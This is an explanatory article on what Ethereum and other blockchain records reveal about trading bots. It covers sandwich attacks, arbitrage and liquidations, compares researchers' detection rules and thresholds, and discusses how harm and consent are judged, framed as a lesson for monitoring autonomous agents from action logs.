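# What On-Chain Evidence Shows About Monitoring Autonomous Trading Agents

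## What a public blockchain records about a trading bot

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. Ethereum, launched in 2015, is the blockchain researchers have studied most closely for trading. It records payments in its own currency, ether (ETH), and also runs programs, which developers have used to build exchanges and lending services. Trading bots are software that watches these markets and sends orders without a person approving each one.

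A public blockchain's ledger permanently records every trade a bot completes on the chain. This makes it an action log, a record of what an agent did but not why. The log can be read by any outsider, meaning someone without access to the bot, its code or its operator (the person or organisation that controls it). How much an outsider can work out from the log matters beyond finance because anyone who monitors AI agents may have little more than a similar log.

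### One swap, from wallet to block

Suppose a trader wants to buy 10,000 UNI with DAI on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. UNI and DAI are tokens, units that programs on Ethereum keep count of.

The trader first needs an account, and *Ethereum accounts*, a page in Ethereum's developer documentation, explains that creating one is free. Software generates a random private key, computes a public key from it, and shortens a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of the public key to a 42-character address. Whoever holds the private key controls the account. The address is a pseudonym, since nobody has to register a name. One operator can hold any number of addresses, and a new address has no visible tie to an old one until, for example, money moves between them.

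Uniswap is made up of smart contracts, a different kind of account. A smart contract is a program stored and run by the blockchain. It has an address but no private key, it runs only when a transaction calls it, and its code cannot change after deployment. This swap uses a contract called an automated market maker, or pool, which holds two tokens and sets their price by formula, so each purchase of UNI raises the price of the next.

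Wallet software then creates a transaction, a signed instruction from the trader's account. *Transactions*, another page of the same documentation, lists what it contains: the sender's and recipient's addresses, the signature, a running count of the account's transactions, any ether sent, limits on the fee, and a data field. In a swap, the data field specifies which contract function to run, how much to pay, and the worst price the trader will accept. The raw data is a string of bytes that means little by itself. The documentation decodes an example whose first four bytes match several known functions. A reader can identify it as a token transfer, and the remaining bytes as a recipient and an amount, only because somebody uploaded the contract's source code to a public site.

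So far the transaction is visible only to the trader and to the wallet or app that prepared it. No outsider will ever see why the trader wants UNI or which other trades they considered and dropped.

The transaction then travels to whoever will put it into a block. On Ethereum it ordinarily goes through the public mempool, where transactions wait to enter a block. Each computer on the network keeps its own mempool, and anyone who runs such a computer can read the order there, including its price limit, before it takes effect. The mempool is not part of the blockchain, so a transaction that its sender replaces with a newer version leaves no record on the chain. For *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied bots that outbid one another with such replacements. Because on-chain data did not suffice, they built their own archive, using six modified Ethereum nodes in several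 data centres, and saved more than 300 gigabytes of observations over nine months.

A trader can also skip the public mempool and send the order straight to block producers, which is called private order flow. The public then can't see the transaction until it is in a block, but some intermediaries can. Flashbots' *Overview*, the guide to one such channel, warns users that the firms assembling blocks can see all incoming transactions and could exploit that access, and that the relays that pass finished blocks to validators can read them too.

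Other blockchains make different information public. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including Solana, Tron and Monad, which are independent chains, and Base and Arbitrum, which are secondary networks built on Ethereum.

| Chain and route | Who can read a transaction before it is in a block |
|---|---|
| Ethereum, public mempool | Anyone who runs a node |
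| Ethereum, private channel | The builders who assemble blocks |
| Ethereum, order-flow auction | The auction's operator, and bot operators who bid to trade right after the transaction; how much they see varies by auction |
| Solana, Monad | The validators whose turn to produce a block is coming up |
| Base, Arbitrum | The single sequencer that orders all transactions |
| Tron | Anyone who runs a node; transactions enter the block in order of arrival |

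A block is an ordered batch of transactions. The block producer, who chooses and orders them, is a miner on older chains and a validator, builder, leader or sequencer on others. On Ethereum, the protocol pseudo-randomly picks one validator for each twelve-second slot from those who have deposited at least 32 ETH. That validator can fill the block from its own pool of pending transactions, as *Block proposal* describes, but most validators now take a finished block from a specialist builder. Builders bid for the slot, and the validator signs for the best-paying block before seeing its contents. ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a study by the European Union's securities regulator, cites an estimate that 85 to 95 per cent of Ethereum blocks have been produced this way since November 2022.

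The software that splits the work between builders and validators is optional. An upgrade named Glamsterdam would write this split into Ethereum's own rules, according to Chowdhary's *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026). The upgrade was still in testing in late November 2026. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) gives a date for a test network but not for the main network.

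After a validator broadcasts the block, the other validators re-run its transactions in order and check that they get the same result. Each block contains a hash of the one before it, so changing a past block would invalidate every later block and, as *Blocks* puts it, everyone running the chain would notice. The chain also records failed trades. If the price has moved past the trader's limit by the time the swap runs, the contract cancels the exchange, but the transaction stays in the block and the trader still pays a fee.

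If the swap succeeds, the token contracts write event logs, which are short, standardised records of what happened. The most common type is the transfer event, which records who sent tokens, who received them and how many. jdourlens (2020) uses it as an example in *Logging data from smart contracts with events*. The logs are meant for people and outside software. Contracts cannot read them, according to *Events and logs*, part of the manual for Hyperledger Besu, an Ethereum program. Most research on trading bots starts from such logs because they save researchers from decoding every contract.

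Anyone can now look up the trader's address, the amounts of DAI and UNI, the fee, the address that collected it, and the transactions that ran just before and after. The block doesn't record whether the order arrived publicly or privately, so an outsider can only infer this by checking a copy of the mempool that someone saved. Only the builder knows what it left out of the block and why it chose this order over another.

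### How trading bots profit from ordering

Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit that someone can make by choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Block producers make that choice, so in principle all of the profit belongs to them. In practice, according to the Ethereum documentation's page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, searchers do much of the work. They run bots to find these opportunities and pay the block producer for a good position. For the most contested trades, that payment can reach 90 per cent of the revenue or more.

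Arbitrage means profiting from price differences between markets. A bot buys a token where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive, often in a single transaction that is cancelled if either trade fails. In one example from the documentation, a searcher turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH by exploiting a difference in the ether-DAI price between two exchanges.

Liquidation occurs in on-chain lending, where borrowers must deposit collateral. If the collateral's value falls too low relative to the debt, the lending contract lets anyone repay the loan and take collateral worth more than the repayment, so searchers compete to do this first.

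In a sandwich attack, a bot profits at the expense of another trader, such as the one with the 10,000 UNI order. The bot detects the pending purchase and buys UNI just before it (the front leg), which raises the price the trader pays. The trader's purchase pushes the price higher still, and the bot sells just after it (the back leg).

Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, trace the idea of maximal extractable value to August 2014, before Ethereum launched. An algorithmic trader writing as pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners, who then produced the blocks, could place their own trades before and after a customer's. Five years later, Daian and colleagues' *Flash Boys 2.0* gave the first systematic account of the bots and coined the term "miner extractable value". "Maximal" replaced "miner" as the term came to cover other block producers, including the validators who took over from miners on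 Ethereum.

Most of these bots are conventional programs that follow rules written by a person, and some of the rules are crude. The documentation describes "generalized frontrunners", bots that copy any pending transaction, replace the sender's address with their own, run the copy privately to see whether it makes money, and submit it with a higher fee if it does. These bots have no model of the trade they are copying or the person behind it. Applying findings about conventional bots to AI agents requires a separate argument, which could be wrong.

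### What the record leaves out

An investigator of ordinary market abuse expects to obtain account names, correspondence and trading records from several venues. An outsider studying a blockchain can see activity on one venue in great detail, but lacks the following.

- The operator's legal identity. The record lists addresses, with no registry that connects them to names. Daian and colleagues came across traders who wrote to a bot on the public comment page for its address, asking for their money back after a mistaken order. One offered the excuse of being a single parent in a job they hated. Nobody can verify these pleas, but they do suggest how little a victim has to go on.
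- Trades on conventional exchanges. Some bots buy on the chain and sell on an exchange that a company runs on its own servers, or the reverse. ESMA classes this as "off-chain" MEV. Only half of the trade reaches the public ledger, where it looks like any other purchase or sale.
- Messages between operators. Two people can agree in a chat group to stay out of each other's way, and the chain will contain nothing except trades that do not collide.
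- Reasons. A high fee may come from a user who is in a hurry or from a bot that means to get in front of someone, as ESMA notes. A bot may also be reacting to a signal from elsewhere, such as a price on another exchange, and then only its reaction is on the chain.
- Source code. The chain stores a contract's code in compiled form, which is laborious to read, and publishing the original is up to the author. The larger gap is that the program which decides when to trade usually runs on the operator's own machine. The contract on the chain may do no more than carry out its orders.
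- Plans never carried out. In a private auction such as Flashbots', losing bids "remain unknown to the public". Trades that a bot computed and then judged unprofitable leave even less behind.

### Five questions for an outsider

Monitoring a bot from outside means trying to answer five questions: what it did, whether it harmed anyone, who runs it, whether it acted together with others, and whether it deceived anybody. Each question requires more information that the blockchain doesn't record than the one before. A trade that Daian and colleagues reconstructed illustrates this.

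On 15 November 2018, a user of the TokenStore exchange offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. In a single transaction, a bot bought Free Coin from a seller for about 0.14 ETH and sold it to that user for 0.93 ETH, making about 0.77 ETH after the fee.

All of that comes from the chain, and anyone can recompute it. To establish what a bot did, an outsider needs only to decode the contracts involved and apply the same definition of terms such as "arbitrage" to every transaction. A bad definition will mislabel many trades.

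Judging harm also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The buyer plainly overpaid, but the offer was open to everyone and a second address was bidding for the same trade, so the buyer would very likely have lost the money even if this bot had not bid. With no bots at all, the buyer might have noticed the mistake and cancelled. The log records only the price paid, so an outsider has to decide what the buyer should have paid, and reasonable people will choose different baselines.

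Both of those inquiries can focus on a single trade and the market around it. Identifying who runs the bot takes more evidence, because the transaction shows only an address. An outsider has to search a long history for shared funds, contracts or patterns of behavior to group that address with others under one operator, and needs off-chain information to name the operator. Daian and colleagues counted each sending address separately and left further identification to future work.

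To tell whether bots colluded, an outsider first needs to know which addresses share an operator. The two addresses that bid for the Free Coin trade may have belonged to rivals, to partners, or to a single operator, in which case there was no collusion between them. Even if the operators were known to be different, an outsider would need evidence of an understanding between them, because two programs that read the same prices will often behave alike without any contact.

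Deception requires the most evidence because it depends on what people believed. Someone must have meant to create a false impression, and another party must have been open to it. For example, if an address places a large order and cancels it moments later, the chain records the same entries whether the operator wanted other traders to see demand that was not there or the bot was responding to a new price elsewhere.

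## Recognising a sandwich attack from the record

A blockchain's log lists swaps separately and doesn't label any of them as part of a sandwich attack, so an outsider who wants to know what a bot did has to work out which swaps belong together. Researchers do this with a detection rule, a fixed test that a program runs on every swap in the record. The rules are based on how a pool sets its price.

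### How a sandwich moves the price

The simplest automated market maker holds x units of one token and y units of another and keeps their product constant (x × y = k). A trader who pays in one token can take out only as much of the other as leaves the product unchanged, so each purchase raises the price of the next.

In a simplified example, a pool charges no fees and holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar. The price is 2,000 USDC per ETH, and the product of the two amounts is 2 billion, which stays constant when someone trades. A trader spends 20,000 USDC. The pool then holds 2,020,000 USDC, so it must hold 2,000,000,000 ÷ 2,020,000 = 990.099 ETH, and the trader gets the other 9.901 ETH.

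Now suppose a bot spends 10,000 USDC just before this trade and sells everything it bought just after.

| Trade | Pays | Gets | ETH left in pool | USDC left in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front leg | 10,000 USDC | 4.975 ETH | 995.025 | 2,010,000 |
| Victim | 20,000 USDC | 9.803 ETH | 985.222 | 2,030,000 |
| Back leg | 4.975 ETH | 10,199 USDC | 990.197 | 2,019,801 |

The victim gets 9.803 ETH instead of 9.901, and the bot makes a profit of about 199 USDC. The 0.098 ETH difference is one possible measure of the victim's loss.

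If the pool charges a 0.3 per cent fee on each trade, the same sandwich earns only about 138 USDC, and the bot still has to pay for its place in the block. The victim's price limit matters more than fees. A bot that spent 20,000 USDC on the front leg would earn about 396 USDC, but the victim would then get only 9.707 ETH. A victim who accepts at most one per cent less than the quoted 9.901 ETH limits the front leg to roughly 10,000 USDC. If the bot spent much more, the contract would cancel the victim's purchase and the bot would be left holding the ETH it had bought.

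Many newer pools concentrate their funds in chosen price ranges, so the price moves faster in some ranges than in others. According to *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a bot gains most in these pools by pushing the victim's trade into a range that holds little money. The order of trades stays the same.

### Turning the pattern into a rule

A program can look for this pattern with five tests.

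1. The trades must use the same pool, because a purchase in one pool does not directly move the price in another. The program therefore sorts all swaps by pool. For the fourth version of the exchange Uniswap, whose logs name only a shared contract, Gogol and colleagues also sort by token pair.
2. The trades must come in the right order: a possible front leg, then somebody else's swap, then a possible back leg. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how far apart the two legs may be.
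3. The directions must fit. The front leg and the victim buy the same token, and the back leg sells it.
4. The amounts should match. In the example the bot buys 4.975 ETH and sells 4.975 ETH, and two unrelated traders would seldom hit the same figure. The rule needs some tolerance, because a bot may keep a little of the token or sell it in pieces.
5. One party must be behind both legs, and a different party behind the victim's trade. Comparing addresses is not enough for this. Thousands of strangers trade through the same public router contract, so the address that called the pool may be identical for all of them, while one bot may sign its two legs from two accounts.

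Torres, Camino and State in 2021, and Qin, Zhou and Gervais in 2022, published early measurements of front-running on Ethereum. Qin's team looked within single blocks and linked the two legs by their sender, or by the recipient if the bot traded through its own contract. Gogol and colleagues still follow that approach. Chi, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Remeasuring the Arbitrage and Sandwich Attacks of Maximal Extractable Value in Ethereum* that the original method covered 12 applications and could not detect a sandwich with more than two attack transactions.

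### Three rule sets from 2026

Three studies from 2026 build on the same tests but make different choices. In January, Gogol and colleagues examined whether sandwiches occur at all on layer-2 chains, the secondary networks built on Ethereum. In September, Heimbach and colleagues looked for attacks on transactions that were supposed to be protected. In November, Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, needed a clean count of trading bots to study what happens to them when AI services fail.

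| | Gogol and colleagues | Heimbach and colleagues | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record searched | Five layer-2 chains, January to September 2025 | Six chains, July 2023 to June 2026 | Ethereum, September 2024 to October 2026 |
| Distance between legs | Same block | Up to five blocks; on Solana, up to three validators' turns | Same block |
| Amounts | Not in the rule; checked afterwards | Within 1%; looser on Solana | Within 10% |
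| Link between legs | Same sender, or same private contract | Same sender, recurring pair of senders, or same contract; on Solana, same wallet or a token transfer between two | Same sender, or a contract with separately established common control |
| Bot's other trading | Examined afterwards | Part of the rule | Not in the rule |
| What one count means | One front leg, victim and back leg | One attack on one pool | One attacker transaction |

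Heimbach and colleagues number their tests H1 to H3. H1 checks the structure of the trades, adding up consecutive swaps in the same direction so that a bot cannot avoid detection by splitting a leg in two. H2 allows each swap only one role, so a victim cannot also be a leg of another candidate sandwich, and a front leg cannot also be a back leg elsewhere. H3 requires that, over its whole history, the bot has made at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60 per cent of them were profitable before fees, and sandwich legs make up at least 25 per cent of all its swaps. H3 is needed because a bot that trades constantly in both directions will sometimes produce the sandwich pattern by chance.

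Wu favours precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) over recall (the share of real cases that the rule flags). Each front leg must pair with exactly one back leg, and Wu records anything more complicated separately, outside the totals. Wu sets aside 401,045 multi-victim candidates this way and counts 2,558,637 attacker transactions. The data collection also misses a few cases. When Wu audited one full day, 15 June 2026, the collector had missed transactions on unlisted types of pool equal in number to 1.4 per cent of those it selected, and 4.1 per cent of the selected transactions included a trade it could not read.

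Comparing the headline totals makes little sense. Heimbach and colleagues report 1,786,785 sandwiches on Ethereum's public mempool, but over a different period and in a different unit. Bots often use one front transaction and one back transaction to attack victims in two pools at once. Heimbach and colleagues count that as two sandwiches, while Wu counts it as two attacker transactions, the same as for an ordinary sandwich on one pool.

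Victims are even harder to count. If several people buy between the two legs, Heimbach and colleagues count them all, though they acknowledge that the bot was probably targeting only one. This happens in 36 per cent of sandwiches on Solana, where they also require a victim to trade at least one per cent of the front leg's amount and to get a worse price than the bot did.

### Coincidences that pass the tests

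Gogol and colleagues applied their rule to the five layer-2 chains and flagged 54,527 triples of front leg, victim and back leg, 50,952 of them on Base. They concluded that over 95 per cent failed basic economic checks and were probably not sandwiches.

Such a triple can arise by accident. For example, an arbitrage bot buys ETH from a pool because the price is higher elsewhere. A moment later the price elsewhere drops, and the bot sells ETH back to the same pool. If another trader buys ETH from the pool in between, the three swaps pass the tests for pool, order, direction and sender, even though the bot never detected the other trader's swap. On these chains it usually couldn't have detected that swap in advance, because pending orders are visible only to the sequencer.

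Some of the checks give convincing evidence that many of the flagged triples were not sandwiches. A sandwich bot sells what it bought, so its two legs should be about the same size. On Base, they were within 10 per cent of each other in only 14.3 per cent of the triples. The share was 24.6 per cent on Arbitrum and below 14.3 per cent on the other three chains. The correlation between the sizes of the two legs on Base was 0.35, but it should be close to 1 for genuine sandwiches. Flagged addresses on Base also had a median of only 14 supposed sandwiches in nine months, although they sent a median of about 6,300 transactions a day.

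The profit check is much weaker. Gogol and colleagues estimated each bot's profit with a formula instead of adding up what it paid and received. For a pool without fees, the formula comes to (F × V − F²) ÷ L, where F is the front leg, V is the victim's trade and L is the pool's reserve of the token being spent. This disagrees with the constant-product rule from which they derive it. For the worked example above, the formula gives 50 USDC, while the exact arithmetic gives 199. The formula also implies that the best front leg is half the size of the victim's trade, but the exact profit keeps rising past that point, up to the largest front leg the victim's price limit allows. A front leg of some other size therefore doesn't rule out an attack. Their finding that the median triple on Base lost 2.23 dollars after costs rests on a version of the same formula, so it should be given little weight.

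They also don't show how they combined the checks to get 95 per cent. Relying on that exact number would be a mistake, but the main conclusion holds because neither the mismatch between the legs nor the bots' other trading depends on the formula. Heimbach and colleagues applied stricter tests to three years of data and found 1,889 sandwiches on Base and none on Arbitrum.

This error rate depends on the chain as much as on the rule. Real attacks are common in Ethereum's public mempool, so even a crude rule should be right most of the time there, but on a chain with hardly any real attacks, most of what the same rule flags will be coincidence.

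### One threshold and a million sandwiches

H3 removes many of these coincidences by applying criteria to the bot as well as the trade, but the total then depends on the cutoff chosen. Heimbach and colleagues tested this by changing the minimum share of a bot's swaps that must be sandwich legs.

| Minimum share | Ethereum, public mempool: bots | Sandwiches | Solana: bots | Sandwiches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
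| 10% | 237 | 2.74 million | 14,808 | 34.9 million |
| 25% (chosen) | 195 | 1.79 million | 8,631 | 28.0 million |
| 33% | 174 | 0.76 million | 6,449 | 24.3 million |
| 50% | 134 | 0.57 million | 3,582 | 18.0 million |
| 60% | 105 | 0.47 million | 2,297 | 15.6 million |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 33 per cent removes more than half of the public-mempool sandwiches on Ethereum. Nearly all of that drop comes from one bot with 985,291 sandwiches, whose legs make up 29.3 per cent of its swaps. Before fees, 98.7 per cent of its sandwiches made money, a rate too high over that many sandwiches to be accidental. The bot is very likely a real attacker, and the higher threshold would exclude it because it also does a lot of other trading. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent instead adds 42 bots and almost a million sandwiches, but the totals alone don't show how many of those are genuine.

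Heimbach and colleagues defend the 25 per cent threshold by arguing that every bot they verified by hand is well above it and that small changes to it barely affect the results. For private transactions on Ethereum, any threshold from 25 to 60 per cent does give the same seven bots and 30,607 sandwiches. In the public mempool and on Solana, however, the count falls each time the threshold is raised. The minimum success rate has the same problem on Solana, where bots range continuously from poor to excellent and no cut-off divides them into two groups.

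The tolerance for matching amounts has little effect once the bots have been selected. Tightening it from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent removes at most about 0.2 per cent of the sandwiches on Ethereum, Tron and Base.

Thresholds also exclude some bots that may be attackers. Heimbach and colleagues think two bots on Base plausibly were, since both passed every other test, but left them out because each had 74 sandwiches and the minimum was 100. A bot could also deliberately stay below the 25 per cent threshold by making enough ordinary trades, though it would have to pay the fees on them.

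### An attack outside the rule's window

Gogol and colleagues' rule compares trades only within a single block. They list this as a limitation and call sandwiches across blocks "theoretically possible, though empirically rare".

Heimbach and colleagues found a series of sandwich attacks on Base in February 2025, within the nine months that the earlier study covers. Three wallets were buying one obscure token after another, spending a similar amount of ether roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot anticipated these purchases and bought the tokens first. In one case, it spent 0.000688 WETH, a tokenised form of ether, on a token called ANNON in block 26,721,580. One of the wallets spent 0.0758 WETH on ANNON in the next block, and two blocks after that the bot sold its ANNON for 0.000726 WETH. The wallet's purchases were so predictable that the bot didn't need to see the order in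 advance. All 239 of the bot's sandwiches spanned more than one block.

The connection between the two studies is an inference, since neither team ran its rule on the other's data. But a program that groups swaps by block before comparing them cannot pair a front leg in one block with a back leg in another, so it must have missed this bot completely. A wider window might not have been enough either, because the front leg in that round was less than one per cent of the victim's trade, and Gogol and colleagues would have expected closer to half.

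Heimbach and colleagues report no other sandwich bot on Base during those nine months. If they are right, none of the 50,952 triples that the simple rule flagged on Base was an attack by a dedicated sandwich bot, and the rule missed the only such bot operating there.

The miss is financially trivial. The bot made 206 dollars before fees, which fits Gogol and colleagues' view that sandwiches on these chains are rare and hardly worth attempting. Still, they could not have discovered the gap by inspecting their results more carefully, because checking flagged cases can reveal false alarms but not attacks that the rule never considered.

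### A disputed count of private sandwiches

Researchers sometimes agree that a sandwich took place but disagree about what kind it was. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, counted 2,932 sandwiches against private transactions on Ethereum in November and December 2024. Heimbach and colleagues report "substantially fewer".

Mancino and Rezzoli began with labels from ZeroMEV, a service that tags transactions as front legs, back legs or victims. They paired each front leg with the next back leg from the same address in the same block, and kept the pair if a victim from another address lay between them. They classed a victim as private if it did not appear in Mempool Dumpster, an archive of the public mempool.

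A transaction can also be missing because the archive was not working properly, and Heimbach and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to such outages. They classed a missing transaction as private only if the archive was working properly at the time, and as unknown if it held fewer than half the transactions expected for that hour. They then removed any private transactions that also appeared in a second, internal collection at Flashbots.

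Even a small gap in the archive could greatly inflate the count of private victims, because public victims far outnumber them. Mancino and Rezzoli counted 123,030 public victims and 3,126 private ones. If every victim had been public and the archive had missed one in 40, they would have got almost the same result. Nobody has shown that the archive missed that many of these victims, and some of the private sandwiches are presumably real. But Mancino and Rezzoli describe all their estimates as lower bounds, and gaps in the archive would make this one too high. They did rule out another source of error. A block's contents are exposed if the network later discards it, but only eight of the private victims were in such blocks.

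The rest of the disagreement may come from different definitions. Heimbach and colleagues wanted bots that specialise in private transactions, so they kept a bot only if at least 66 per cent of its sandwiches had exclusively private victims. This cut their list from 31 bots to seven, of which one was active in November 2024 and none in December. Mancino and Rezzoli had no such requirement, so they count all 1,901 private sandwiches they attribute to a single address, regardless of what else that address was doing.

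### Detectors that do without a fixed pattern

Fixed patterns also miss attacks with an unusual structure. Chi and colleagues describe a sandwich with three attack transactions and three victims that left the attacker with more of both tokens. A rule that expects one purchase and one equal sale would have missed it, because the amounts did not match between the first and second attack transactions or between the second and third.

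To avoid such misses, Chi and colleagues wrote more flexible methods and ran them on Ethereum's history up to August 2023. Their arbitrage detector, for example, draws a graph of all the swaps in a transaction, looks for a loop and checks whether the trader made a profit, regardless of the order in which the swaps ran. The new methods found 16.44 per cent more arbitrages than the best earlier ones, but only 1.19 per cent more sandwiches. Chi and colleagues also report very low rates of false positives and false negatives. The small gain in sandwiches suggests that those with unusual structures were uncommon at the time, though the comparison leaves out any attacks that both the old and new methods missed.

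The most rigorous detector of this type dates from August 2026 and detects arbitrage, not sandwiches. Arbitrage should be easier to detect, since the kind it looks for fits into one transaction and has no victim to identify. In *If It Walks Like an Arbitrage*, Khayam, Kolli and colleagues (2026) arrange the token transfers in a transaction as a tree that follows the calls between contracts. Sixteen rules then join the transfers into longer chains until no more can be joined. The program, which needs no list of known exchanges, reports an arbitrage if a chain returns to the address where it began, in the same token and with a surplus.

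A computer-checked proof guarantees that such a loop exists among the decoded transfers for 99.2 per cent of the program's detections. The proof does not cover arbitrages that the program misses, and it does not show whether "a loop with a surplus" is the right definition.

Khayam and colleagues tested the program on 220,000 Ethereum blocks from November 2025 and compared the results with labels from EigenPhi, a widely used commercial platform. The program flagged 83.5 per cent of the transactions that EigenPhi had flagged, and reported 60,199 profitable arbitrages that were missing from EigenPhi's labels.

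A second comparison, on a separate set of 1,000 blocks, added ArbiNet, a neural network trained on transactions from September 2022. At least one of the three systems flagged 3,193 transactions, and all three flagged 1,158 of them, or 36 per cent. Some of the disagreement arose because ArbiNet missed arbitrages that ran through contracts written after its training. It also raised false alarms on services that settle many people's trades in one batch, because it detected a loop without checking that the tokens matched.

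### Scoring a detector without an answer key

A detector's accuracy is normally the share of cases it gets right, so measuring it requires knowing the right answers. On a public blockchain, the bots' operators are the ones who know them. Khayam and colleagues state that no public, independently labelled set of arbitrages exists. Sandwich attacks are even harder to label, because the right answer includes whom the bot was targeting, or whether it was targeting anyone.

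Researchers therefore use substitutes, and "accuracy" means something different with each. The most common substitute is agreement with another detector. Two detectors can agree because both are right or because they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are more likely when one detector builds on the other, as Mancino and Rezzoli's count builds on ZeroMEV's labels. New reference labels can also stop being available. EigenPhi closed its public service in June 2026, so researchers can compare future detectors only with what it labelled before then.

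Checking cases by hand is better but still limited. Khayam and colleagues inspected 200 of their confirmed arbitrages and found no errors, which puts the true error rate below 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This is good evidence of precision, although the inspectors had built the program themselves. The check does not measure recall, which would require a list of all arbitrages that exist.

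To assess recall, they examined 200 transactions that EigenPhi had flagged and their program had not. They judged 18 to be real arbitrages. Of the rest, 127 contained no arbitrage loop and 55 contained loops that ended in a different token from the one they started with. But they sorted these cases using their own program's output. They acknowledge the circularity and promise an independent check with a standard loop-finding algorithm. Even that would only test whether the program follows its definition correctly. If EigenPhi counts a loop that ends in another token as an arbitrage, an algorithm can't determine which definition is right.

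Evidence from outside the trading record occasionally helps confirm a sandwich attack. In August 2023, a fault on Base exposed pending transactions that should have been hidden, and the incident reports and software fixes are public. Heimbach and colleagues found a bot whose 202 sandwiches all fell within the 16 days around that incident. Its fees closely followed those of its victims, even when the victims' fees varied widely, which would be hard to do without seeing their orders. The incident reports are independent of the detection rule, so they support its classification of those 202 cases, but they don't help estimate how many other attacks the rule missed during the same 16 days.

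## Deciding whether a trade did harm

A detection rule can find a sandwich attack, but measuring the harm requires comparing the price the trader got with the price they would have got without the bot. Harm here means the difference between the two prices multiplied by the size of the trade.

### Loss against a counterfactual price

An outsider can easily calculate the harm from a sandwich attack by deleting the front leg, rerunning the victim's swap and comparing the results, because pools set prices by formula. In the earlier worked sandwich, with a 0.3 per cent pool fee, the victim loses ETH worth about 199 USDC. The bot makes only 138 USDC, and the other 60 or so goes in fees to liquidity providers, who deposit the tokens that the pool trades. A bot's profit is easy to add up from token transfers, but it understates the victim's loss.

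A bot can also do harm without making a profit. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach and colleagues found that 8.1 per cent of private-flow sandwiches on Ethereum and 12 per cent of those on Solana were unprofitable even before fees. In nearly all of the unprofitable cases on Ethereum, another trade in the same pool came between the two legs of the sandwich. The front leg of an unprofitable sandwich had still pushed the price against the victim.

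The calculation assumes, among other things, that the victim would have traded anyway at the same point in the block and that no other bot would have stepped in. The second assumption is doubtful in Ethereum's public mempool, as the rival bid for the Free Coin trade showed.

Judging harm also requires putting a value on the tokens. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on Flashbots' discussion forum, examines a sandwich that a data site listed as making a profit of $2.36 million. The bot's last swap priced a tiny fraction of a token at half a dollar, which implied a price of $5 billion per token. The site applied that price to the bot's remaining tokens, which would have sold for less than a cent.

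Knowing the bot's target matters less for assessing harm than for judging intent. In the 36 per cent of Solana sandwiches that enclose several possible victims, the front leg raised the price for everyone who bought between the legs, so an outsider can add up their losses without knowing which of them the bot targeted.

A large loss also does not prove that a bot caused it. On 12 March 2026, a trader used the website of Aave, a lending service, to swap $50 million of the token USDT for Aave tokens worth about $37,000. According to DL News' *Bungled $50m Aave trade highly unlikely to be money laundering, experts say*, the trader accepted this price despite on-screen warnings, and more than a dozen bots then rushed to collect the surplus. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* cites reports that one bot made $9.9 million through a sandwich attack.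 CoW Swap, the service that handled the trade, instead described "significant backrun activity".

The difference in wording matters because a backrun comes after the customer's trade, so it can't have worsened the price. If the bots did nothing else, the customer would have received the same $37,000 without them, so by the counterfactual definition they did no harm.

### Arbitrage and liquidations

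ESMA credits arbitrage with closing price gaps between exchanges, which pools need because they can't update their own prices. Arbitrage doesn't sandwich another trader's transaction, but liquidity providers bear the cost.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, and the price on a conventional exchange rises from 2,000 to 2,020 USDC. A bot will buy from the pool until the two prices match. Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib (2024), in *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance*, derive the most it can earn:

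profit = L × (√q − √p)² ÷ ((1 − f) × √p)

Here p is the pool's price before the trade, q is the outside price after deducting both venues' fees, f is the pool's fee, and L is the square root of the product of the pool's two reserves. With no fees, the bot in the example buys about 5 ETH and earns 50 USDC. If the outside price had risen by 2 per cent instead of 1, the bot would have earned 198 USDC, roughly four times as much.

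Those 50 USDC come from the liquidity providers, whose pool sold ETH for an average of 2,010 when it was worth 2,020. Economists call this loss-versus-rebalancing because they compare the pool with a fund that makes the same trades at the outside price. Compared with a market without the bot, there may be no harm, because the next ordinary buyer might have taken the cheap ETH and left the liquidity providers no better off. The providers also chose to fund the pool and earn fees from everyone who uses it.

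Comparing prices leaves out costs to bystanders. Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib found that arbitrage with outside markets took up more than a tenth of the space in about 40 per cent of the blocks when bitcoin's price was most volatile (the top 0.1 per cent). Fuller blocks raise fees for everyone, including people who aren't trading.

A bot's gain from a liquidation is visible on-chain as the value of the collateral it received minus the debt it repaid. ESMA calls the liquidator an "attacker" but also writes that faster liquidations should benefit users of lending services overall. Without any liquidation, the borrower might have recovered with the market, or the price might have kept falling and left the lenders short. If another bot would have done the same thing a moment later, the borrower lost nothing because of this one. The comparison with another bot is more natural, since anyone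 can liquidate on the same terms under the lending contract.

### The dispute over consent

Some people conclude that the victim of a sandwich bot agreed to the result, because the bot has to stay within the victim's price limit. Blockworks' *Sandwich Attacks* describes both sides of this dispute using the example of jaredfromsubway.eth, a bot that made millions of dollars within weeks. Some see such bots as playing by the rules better than everybody else, while others see them as taking money from unwary traders in a way that would probably be illegal in conventional finance.

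The argument from consent has some force, because a trader who sets a tight limit caps the possible loss. But traders set limits because prices move while an order is waiting, and tolerating a 1 per cent move doesn't mean offering 1 per cent to anyone who can cause it. ESMA notes that users may be unaware that a public mempool exposes their orders, and that they typically don't know what MEV costs them. For those users, a sandwich works like a hidden charge. An outsider can't tell them apart from traders who understood the risk, because the transaction records the limit but not whether a person chose it or a wallet filled it in.

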